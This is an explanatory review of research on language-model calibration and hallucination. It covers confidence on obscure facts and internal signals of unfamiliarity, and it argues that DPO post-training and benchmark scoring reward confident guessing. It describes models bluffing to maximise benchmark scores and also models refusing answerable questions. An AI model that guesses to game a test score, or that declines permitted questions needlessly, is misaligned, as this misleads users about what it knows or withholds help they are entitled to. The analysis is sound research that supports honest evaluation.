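| Model | Facts | Accuracy | ECE |
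|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 59.7% | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 30.1% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 54.0% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 21.3% | 0.479 |

If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, GPT-5 mini's average confidence fell from about 67% to 50%, a drop of 17 points, while its accuracy fell by 30. For the older GPT-4o mini, the same estimate gives an 11-point drop in confidence, while accuracy fell by 33 points. Both are small models, so the flagships in their families may be better or worse calibrated than these figures suggest, but confidence fell less than accuracy in both, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

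Shop catalogues produced a more extreme case. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the recent history of about 300 users, but not the catalogue, and asked for ten recommendations per user, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. For films, 97–99% of the recommended titles were in the catalogue. For Amazon toys, where the catalogue held 890,874 mostly obscure products, the share was 39–51%. Yet average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all the models and catalogues, including one of local businesses. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

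For toys, 52% of Mistral Large's recommendations were in the catalogue when the user's next purchase was a popular item, compared with 28% when it was an obscure one. The model's confidence hardly changed, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Discarding the least confident recommendations barely helped. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, it reduced the share of titles missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 combinations it increased that share.

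Ravikumar gives a more charitable explanation, that the models probably interpreted the request for a confidence figure as a question about how much the user would like the item. Rewording the prompt to refer to the catalogue raised Llama 3.3's average confidence from 75 to 86 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 67 to 53, even though more of Claude's recommendations were now in the catalogue. A real toy can also be missing from the catalogue, so checking titles against it is a poor measure of how often the models made something up. But the check does show that the confidence figures wouldn't help a shop filter its recommendations.

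### When the ranking turns upside down

For rare diseases, one of the confidence scores was worse than having no score. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B put the right disease first in 40.6% of cases when the disease affects at least one person in 100,000, but in only 4.3% of cases when it is rarer than that ("ultra-rare").

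The AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.79 to 0.36 on ultra-rare diseases, with the whole confidence interval below 0.5, though the estimate rests on only about 40 right answers. A doctor who trusted the diagnoses with the highest token probabilities would often have chosen wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Well-known disease names may be easy to predict as text, which could give a wrong but famous diagnosis a higher probability than a right but obscure one.

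The model's stated confidence behaved quite differently. It ranked the ultra-rare answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but its ECE was 0.73, up from 0.42 on the more common diseases. Stated confidence would look like an excellent signal to someone who checked only the AUROC.

It still couldn't make the model useful, for a reason that is simple arithmetic. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, then

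accuracy on the answered cases ≤ min(1, p / c).

At 4.3% accuracy, the model would diagnose 43 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases correctly. If it showed only the 100 diagnoses it was most confident about, at most 43 could be right, even with a perfect ranking. To be right half the time, it could answer for at most 86 patients. The most confident 16% of its diagnoses were actually right 16% of the time. The same limit applies to the 100 obscure questions in the thousand-question example. The model has only 20 right answers among them, so to match its 95% accuracy on familiar questions, it could answer at most 21, even with a perfect ranking.

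Recalibration doesn't help because it changes only the model's confidence, and the model needs more right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, got 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, enough to raise the ceiling at 10% coverage to 100%. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee high accuracy. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered only its most confident 2–3% of cases, the ceiling was also 100%, but its accuracy was about 11%.

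The size of the drop in accuracy depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each case or to each disease. A single disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, supplied 405 of the 1,167 cases of more common diseases in the full collection, and language models do well on it. The small models were 9 to 25 times as accurate on the more common diseases as on the ultra-rare ones when weighted by case, but only 2 to 6 times as accurate when weighted by disease. Accuracy on the ultra-rare cases stayed below 5% with both methods.

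### Is it the language or the difficulty?

Grimbly's study of 16 African languages shows how easy it is to misread differences between regions. The main test used 500 exam questions professionally translated from English. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, which looks like strong evidence that confidence is less trustworthy in those languages.

But accuracy in the African languages was half that in English, and confidence also ranks answers badly on hard English questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly dropped the easiest English questions until accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost vanished.

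That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it sets ordinary African-language questions against the hardest English ones. Grimbly also sorted the questions into ten levels by how often other models got them wrong in English, then compared the languages within each level. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But a question that is easy in English can be hard in Wolof, and accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level. Where accuracy was about equal, so was the AUROC. The data can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions, and Grimbly doesn't claim they can. It therefore makes sense to report both the raw gap and the adjusted one.

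The consequences for a user are the same under either explanation. A model that must keep its error rate in an African language as low as in English could answer only 7.6% of the questions. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall. Recalibrating each language separately cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the model could safely answer stayed the same because recalibration changed the confidence scores without changing their order.

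### A measuring procedure

These studies suggest a way to measure calibration where a model knows little:

1. Fix the regions before looking at any results, using properties that don't depend on the model's answers, such as page views, language or whether an event came after the training cutoff. Someone who searches the results for badly calibrated groups will find a few by chance. If a program does the searching, as in Chen and colleagues' method, test the groups it finds on fresh questions.
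2. Collect verified answers in each region, and check the program that does the marking against human judgements. In Ravikumar's study, a common rule for matching titles put 93.8% of a sample of toys in the catalogue, while a human put 48.9% there. The rule counted a truncated catalogue entry as a match for any longer title that contained its words.
3. Add invented items, such as the names in PHANTOMBENCH, and report them separately. Every definite answer about an invented thing is wrong, so the model's average confidence in such answers is also its calibration error. There are no right answers to rank, so AUROC is undefined.
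4. For each region, report the number of questions, the accuracy, the average confidence minus the accuracy, the Brier score and the AUROC. The simple difference needs no bins and shows the direction of the error, which makes it safer than ECE in a small region. Say where the confidence came from and how refusals count. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions.
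5. Give an interval for every figure, and calculate it by resampling whole subjects or questions. Ten questions about one river are not ten independent tests. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their roughly 940 ultra-rare cases carried as much information as 270 to 320 independent ones, because many patients had the same disease.

The number of questions needed depends on what one wants to show. If a model gets 20 of 100 independent obscure questions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 13% to 29%, which is more than enough to reject a confidence of 87.5%. Proving that a system is good enough can take far more cases. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, a program that compared patients' findings with disease profiles was right on 81% of the tenth of ultra-rare cases where it was most confident. Certifying that its accuracy there is at least 80% would take about 26,600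 patients with ultra-rare diseases, and the study had 4,780.

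## Whether the model registers that it is guessing

Calibration tests need answers that somebody has checked. Researchers who can record a model's internal activity can also look for guesses there. If the activity differs when the model lacks a fact, they can detect a guess before the first word appears, even if nobody knows the right answer. Several studies have found such a difference, but it often has little effect on what the model writes.

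### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each pattern of the model's activity into a few simpler patterns called *features*.

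Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. A single "unknown" feature responded to Michael Joordan, the film *20 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features also responded more often to songs released after the training cutoff.

To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength in the middle of the calculation, a technique called *steering*:

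x_new = x + αd,

where x is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's pattern and α is the size of the push. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Without steering, it declined to answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player. With the "known" feature strengthened, it made up an answer.

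The Wilson Brown case is more dramatic than average, because strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. The interventions were also large, about twice the size of the activity they were added to, and had weaker effects in two bigger models.

The "unknown" feature affects recall too. Certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the weight they gave to known names as well.

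Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions. Post-training seems to have linked an existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names to replies such as "I don't have access to that information".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude declines to answer by default, but familiar names activate features that inhibit this default, which lets it answer. In a test described in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer questions about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, until the researchers injected a signal of familiarity. It then began to hallucinate.

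The mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains. If a user asked what rent Einstein paid for a student room, his familiar name would probably switch off the default refusal, although the training text may hardly mention the rent. An unknown botanist's name would be less likely to switch it off.

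### A familiar name is not a known fact

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested how finely models distinguish degrees of familiarity. The study used 1,200 Polish people and cities, sorted into ten popularity levels by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. It applied linear probes to the activity at the end of each question in twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

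The probes separated real names from invented ones in every family of models. But their scores clearly tracked popularity only in the two families trained heavily on Polish text, where average rank correlations were 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so an obscure Polish writer scored about the same as a famous one. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model built on Llama 3.1. The signal therefore seems to depend on a model's training text, and in some models it identifies invented names much better than real names the model knows little about.

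Even a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar has no effect on the answer if post-training hasn't connected that signal to refusals. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models that declined questions without steering. Steering its activity towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B also had a signal that separated real names from invented ones, but it still answered the questions about obscure people. Even for the most popular tenth of the names, only 16% of its answers were right.

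Predicting whether an answer will be wrong is harder than recognising an unfamiliar name. Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals and looked for a feature that differed between right and wrong answers in an older Gemma chat model. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports of fires whose cause was still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

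A probe may also predict whether an answer is correct from the question alone, without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge. For example, a question that mentions 2025 is harder for a model whose training ended in 2024, and a probe can learn this from the date. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with predictors that saw only the question and its category. On the paper's own set of questions, the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points, within the noise. On two standard sets of questions, the activity of Llama 3.2 3B improved predictions by 21 to 25 points, roughly two to six times the improvement from Qwen3-1.7B's activity on the same sets.

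Kazei suggests a possible reason. During post-training, Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a step.

Kazei's experiments also show a limit of steering. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal made it begin its replies with the usual opening of a refusal ("As..."), but only about a third of these replies went on to decline. Simply forcing the model to start with those words produced refusals at the same rate. Steering it away from refusal turned most refusals into made-up answers but left the correct answers intact. A feature that triggers refusals when a researcher strengthens it may therefore control how a reply begins and be weak evidence of what the model knows.

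### Too little, too late

If the network contains signs that it should decline, something must outweigh them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for it in ten post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, they compared the tokens that could begin an answer with those that could begin a refusal:

margin = highest score of an answer token − highest score of a refusal token.

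A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time.

The tests mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed a document the researchers had removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 (from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and tests). But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The models also declined about a third of the questions they could have answered, and making them decline more readily would have increased that share.

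Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates open, and another pushed them all closed. The gates that resisted the push marked the parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, which the researchers call the *commit-abstain circuit*.

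The parts of the model that favour answering are mostly in earlier layers than those that favour declining. On unanswerable questions, the running total of their contributions favoured answering for the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or declining. The total then dropped sharply if the model declined. If it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and then dropped too little to favour declining.

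Tripling the output of the parts of the model that favour declining cut unsupported answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate unsupported answers. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the output of the parts that favour answering nearly eliminated needless refusals.

The parts of the models that favour answering evidently also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues switched those parts off in another experiment, the models answered *more* often, and the AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average. The models' behaviour is therefore not fully explained by one group of parts that promotes answering and a weaker group that suppresses it.

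Some of the information is lost when the network adds up the contributions of its parts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's parts, and it chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Needless refusals fell from 32% to 13%. The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen parts was correct 69.4% of the time, hardly better than the margin.

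This is good evidence that a model can contain more information about whether to decline than its behaviour shows. It is weaker evidence about guessing at facts, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. The question of Kalai's birthday has a definite answer, and its wording gives no sign that DeepSeek-V3 lacks it. A model that can detect missing information in a passage may still be unable to detect it in its own parameters.

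### What post-training does to confidence

Base models also show uncertainty in how much their answers vary when they are asked the same question repeatedly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests with general-knowledge and maths questions, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, although they got many more answers wrong.

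Nakkiran and colleagues explain this much as Kalai and colleagues do, arguing that pretraining removes errors in the probabilities that are easy to correct. They add that, before it writes anything, the network must contain an estimate of how often it will give its most likely answer. Without that estimate, training could not correct a model that gives the answer too often, because the correction has to lower the answer's probability from the first token on.

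Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 base models using school maths problems. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how much a model's answers would vary. The better the add-on's predictions, the better calibrated the model was. When the model worked through a problem in steps, the add-on had difficulty predicting the answers it would reach, and calibration was poor. For short answers, base models seem to register in advance how uncertain their answer is.

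Post-training often disturbs this match. Many of the post-trained models in the same tests were overconfident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect on the most confident errors. They put 22,267 questions from PopQA and the quiz collection TriviaQA to five open base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. The table gives the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% and the share they made up of all answers that confident:

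| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 (3.9%) | 1,366 (24.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 (2.6%) | 1,768 (25.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 (2.6%) | 596 (10.7%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 (3.2%) | 560 (10.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 (3.7%) | 2,061 (23.5%) |

After post-training, the number of confident errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35. Confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer comparison. That share grew by a factor of 3 to 10. A user who trusted a base model's most confident answers would have been wrong about once in 25 to 40 cases, compared with about once in 4 to 10 for the post-trained versions.

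The 95% threshold is less strict than it sounds. Huang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, using the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

An answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, passes the threshold, but its overall probability is 0.95³, or about 0.86. Even a calibrated model could therefore be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. This makes an error rate of 10% less alarming but doesn't explain a rate of 25%.

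The exact multiples are also unreliable because the paper's appendix gives different counts for some of the same models. In the appendix, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise tenfold instead of 35-fold, and its accuracy goes up after post-training instead of down. But every set of counts shows a large increase in confident errors, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

The chat format explains only some of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models bare questions without it, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated its wrong answer 68.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72.3%, and the right answer rarely appeared. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor check on these errors.

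### Which stage of post-training is responsible?

Researchers can follow the change in Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, because its developers published the model after every stage of training. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict examples of good replies. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

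| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% |

Nakkiran and colleagues found a different pattern in a family of models built on Mistral-7B. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone was still better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. They had expected this because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

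The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors but only doubled their share, since confident right answers also became more common. Huang and colleagues tested a similar Mistral family, and after supervised fine-tuning its confident errors at the 95% threshold fell from 186 to 13. That fall is misleading because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and the many ordinary words in them lower the average probability. At an 80% threshold, it made about 10% more confident errors than the base model. DPO then raised the count at the 95% threshold to 655. Both studies find that DPO greatly increases overconfidence, while the effect of supervised fine-tuning seems to depend on the training recipe.

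Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the effect of DPO. For each pair of replies, it minimises

loss = −ln σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ measures how much training has favoured the preferred reply over the other, and β is a constant. The loss always falls a little further when Δ grows, so training keeps pushing the two replies apart. It does so even when they concern a fact the model never learned and the model has no basis for choosing between them.

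They tested this by capping Δ. A post-trained Mistral-7B started with 1,615 confident errors, compared with fewer than 100 in the base version. After eight training passes over the same preference pairs, it made 2,409 without the cap and 1,559 with it. After one pass, the cap made little difference (1,591 against 1,630). The cap thus prevented the additional errors from heavy training but left most of the original increase in place, so the experiment doesn't prove that unlimited growth of Δ caused that increase.

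### Do confident errors give any warning?

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the network for the origin of confident errors and concluded that these errors show "no early warning signal". This conclusion seems to contradict the studies that found usable signals.

Their main tool was the *logit lens*, which applies the network's last step to the activity at an earlier layer to show which token would rank highest if the calculation stopped there. In confident answers, the top token usually stopped changing only in about the last 15% of the layers, and its lead over the runner-up then grew quickly. The pattern was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

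But the researchers had selected both groups for a final confidence of at least 95%, which excluded any difference that would have shown up as lower confidence at the end. Similarly, a doctor who compares ill and healthy people with normal temperatures can't tell them apart by temperature, but might with a blood test. If Nguyen and colleagues had kept only the questions on which their margin strongly favoured answering, its score for separating answerable from unanswerable questions would probably have been below 0.81.

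The logit lens shows only which tokens rank highest at each layer. A feature for unfamiliar names could be active at a middle layer without changing that ranking.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors. The probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the layer and the version of Mistral-7B. So there is a detectable sign of error even among answers selected for high confidence, but it isn't visible in the leading tokens.

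It is uncertain how much of that warning reflects the model's own state, because the study lacks a control like Kazei's. In one set of counts for the post-trained Mistral-7B, PopQA supplied 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident right answers. A probe that had only learned to recognise PopQA questions would reach an AUROC of about 0.61 on that mix. The probes did better than that, but the kind of fact a question asks about could also have raised their scores.

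The simplest warnings are also too weak to help much. Of Mistral-7B's 5,537 confident answers, 74.6% were right. When Huang and colleagues discarded the fifth with the most spread-out next-token probabilities, accuracy rose to 77.7%. Discarding only wrong answers would have raised it to 93%. Asking the models to say "I do not know" when unsure mostly helped little. In Qwen3-8B it removed 75% of the confident errors, but also 35% of the confident right answers.

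Even when there is a sign that an answer is wrong, the right one may not be available. When the models made confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth, which suggests failed recall. On the more obscure PopQA questions it typically ranked 16th in Qwen3-8B and 42nd in Mistral-7B. Suppressing the model's first choice would usually bring up another wrong answer or a fragment of a word.

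### What carries over to the largest models

The multiples of 10 to 35 can't be applied to the leading commercial models, which are much larger and were post-trained differently. Size alone may not help, since Qwen3-14B did about as badly as Qwen3-8B. But post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer, and the results vary widely between developers, as they did in Giordano and Razniewski's test with invented names.

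Two of the findings raise concern about newer models. Nakkiran and colleagues' account of good calibration no longer holds when a model reasons in steps, because the model can't predict its answer at the outset. The Tülu 3 model made the most confident errors after reinforcement learning. Leading models use both methods. But in Michael and colleagues' tests, reasoning models' stated confidence followed difficulty much better than that of ordinary chat models. A model can have badly calibrated token probabilities and still give a sensible estimate in words.

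The internal signals are more likely to carry over to other models. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar circuit in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. In those models, their classifier improved the choice between answering and declining by about 6 percentage points on two new sets of questions. Lindsey and colleagues showed that a commercial model can have a mechanism for recognising names. They didn't show how often that mechanism misfires in later models, or how well it detects that the model lacks a fact about a familiar person.

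Outside researchers can't easily check whether leading models register that they are guessing, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of these models or of the base versions behind them. Researchers can still count how often a model declines to answer and how often it answers wrongly, but those figures also depend on how its developers rewarded guesses and refusals.

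## Scoring models that may decline to answer

Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions like the one about Kalai's birthday, and the model has learned none of the answers. It scores zero if it always replies "I don't know", but gets about three right by luck if it names a random day each time. Most tests deduct no points for the other 997 answers.

The statistical bound on base models explains why such guesses arise. Kalai and colleagues argue that the guesses persist after post-training largely because of how developers score their models.

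### Why any guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

expected score for declining = 0.

If a wrong answer scores the same as declining, a model gets a higher expected score by answering whenever its chance of being correct is above zero, even if that chance is only 1 in 365. This also applies to a model with web search, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will on average outscore the one that admits when it is unsure.

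Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its grading guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Three of the other nine also use language models for some of the grading, and these models occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

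Adding a test for hallucination may not be enough to offset this. Developers can stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because the word hardly affects other scores. But admitting ignorance lowers the score on nearly every other test, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the mainstream tests themselves.

### A price for wrong answers

Their proposal is to tell the model, in the instructions for each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

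p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the rule becomes ordinary scoring. The table shows the expected score at two other thresholds:

| Chance of being right | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.70 | −2.40 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −0.60 |
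| 80% | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| 95% | +0.90 | +0.80 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

In the invented example of Solveig Tarvik, "Norway" had a 95% chance of being right and "Bergen" 15%. Under either threshold, a model scores best by naming the country and leaving out the town. Ordinary scoring would reward it for guessing the town as well.

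Some school exams work this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, and they tell candidates about the penalty in advance. Most earlier hallucination tests with penalties didn't tell the model about them. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes scoring objective. Without a stated threshold, they add, no imperfect model can be best in general, because a model that answers more questions also makes more errors.

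The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of p. A model that is 87.5% confident about obscure questions but gets only 20% of them right would answer them all at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 2.2 points on each. Running the same questions at several thresholds would expose this overconfidence, and it checks calibration without asking the model to state its confidence. If a model follows the instruction well, more than 90% of the answers it still gives at t = 0.9 should be right.

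### A benchmark that subtracts errors

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, published *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark with a penalty (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton.

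The program also removed or revised ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the final version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard.

Models answer without web search. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and explain that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then marks each reply as correct, wrong, partly correct (such as "25" for the coke question) or not attempted. If c, w, h and d are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the three main measures are

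accuracy = c / (c + w + h + d),

hallucination rate = w / (w + h + d),

index = 100 × (c − w) / (c + w + h + d).

The hallucination rate measures how often, among the questions it did not get right, the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a vaguer one. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. It deducts one point per error, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

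In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but scored lower on the index because they gave more wrong answers.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy, then added new ones. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain why the best scores are much higher than in 2025.

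The current listing, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum reasoning setting, with 79% accuracy and an index of 67. (The index is now called the Net Score.) The other figures follow from these two:

wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions,

questions not answered correctly = 100 − 79 = 21%,

hallucination rate = 12 / 21 ≈ 57%.

When Fable 5.2 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The model declined or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 9% of the questions.

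Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate in the listing, 4%. Its wrong answers therefore make up at most 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three indexes, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's index can't be higher than 64. Combined with the 4% hallucination rate, this limits Carbon's accuracy to about 65%. It must have declined, or answered only in part, at least about a third of the questions.

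For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers than Carbon, but also about 8 to 11 more wrong ones. Users may prefer Fable 5.2 when they can easily check the answers and Carbon when they will act on them without checking.

Results depend on the reasoning setting as well as the model. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Carbon led the benchmark at its high reasoning setting. But *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) noted that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Google's previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon and Carbon's medium setting are both at 4% in the current listing. More reasoning may make Carbon more likely to guess.

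### The chance that an answer is wrong

A hallucination rate of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. Among its fully right and wrong answers, the share of wrong ones is 12/(79 + 12), or about 13%. In general, if A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, then

share of answers that are wrong = H(1 − A) / (A + H(1 − A)).

The share depends on how much a model knows as well as on how readily it guesses. Models from 2025 show how far the two can diverge. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report, leaving partly correct answers out of the last one:

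| Model (2025 version of the test) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was far less likely to guess than GPT-5, but its answers were about as likely to be wrong. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer so few that its errors still outnumbered its correct answers. A low hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't make a model's answers trustworthy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in the current listing, at 8%.

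The hallucination rate matters most in sparse regions. Suppose two models each know 20% of the answers in an obscure subject, and each has the same hallucination rate there as on the whole benchmark. About 70% of the answers given would be wrong at Fable 5.2's rate of 57%, compared with 14% at Carbon's rate of 4%. These figures are only an illustration, because the rates probably vary between subjects. For example, a model may decline more often when a question contains an unfamiliar name.

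These shares don't measure how often chatbots err in everyday use, because the benchmark contains only hard questions and many chatbots can search the web. Results also vary by subject. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

### Objections to penalties

One objection is that nobody can say what the right penalty is. An invented drug dose does more harm than an invented quiz answer, and Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty matched to real harm would depend on the task and the user. But they argue that the confidence threshold for answering can be arbitrary as long as the instructions state it. All models then face the same rule, and a good model can adjust to any threshold.

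That makes the test fair, but the choice of threshold can still decide which model scores higher. If neither model changed its answers, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 with three points off for each error instead of one. Carbon would overtake it if Carbon's accuracy is above about 49%. AA-Omniscience's instructions call for confidence but don't give a number. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure will decline questions that it has a 70% chance of getting right. With one point off for each error, it will forgo an average of 0.4 points on each of those questions.

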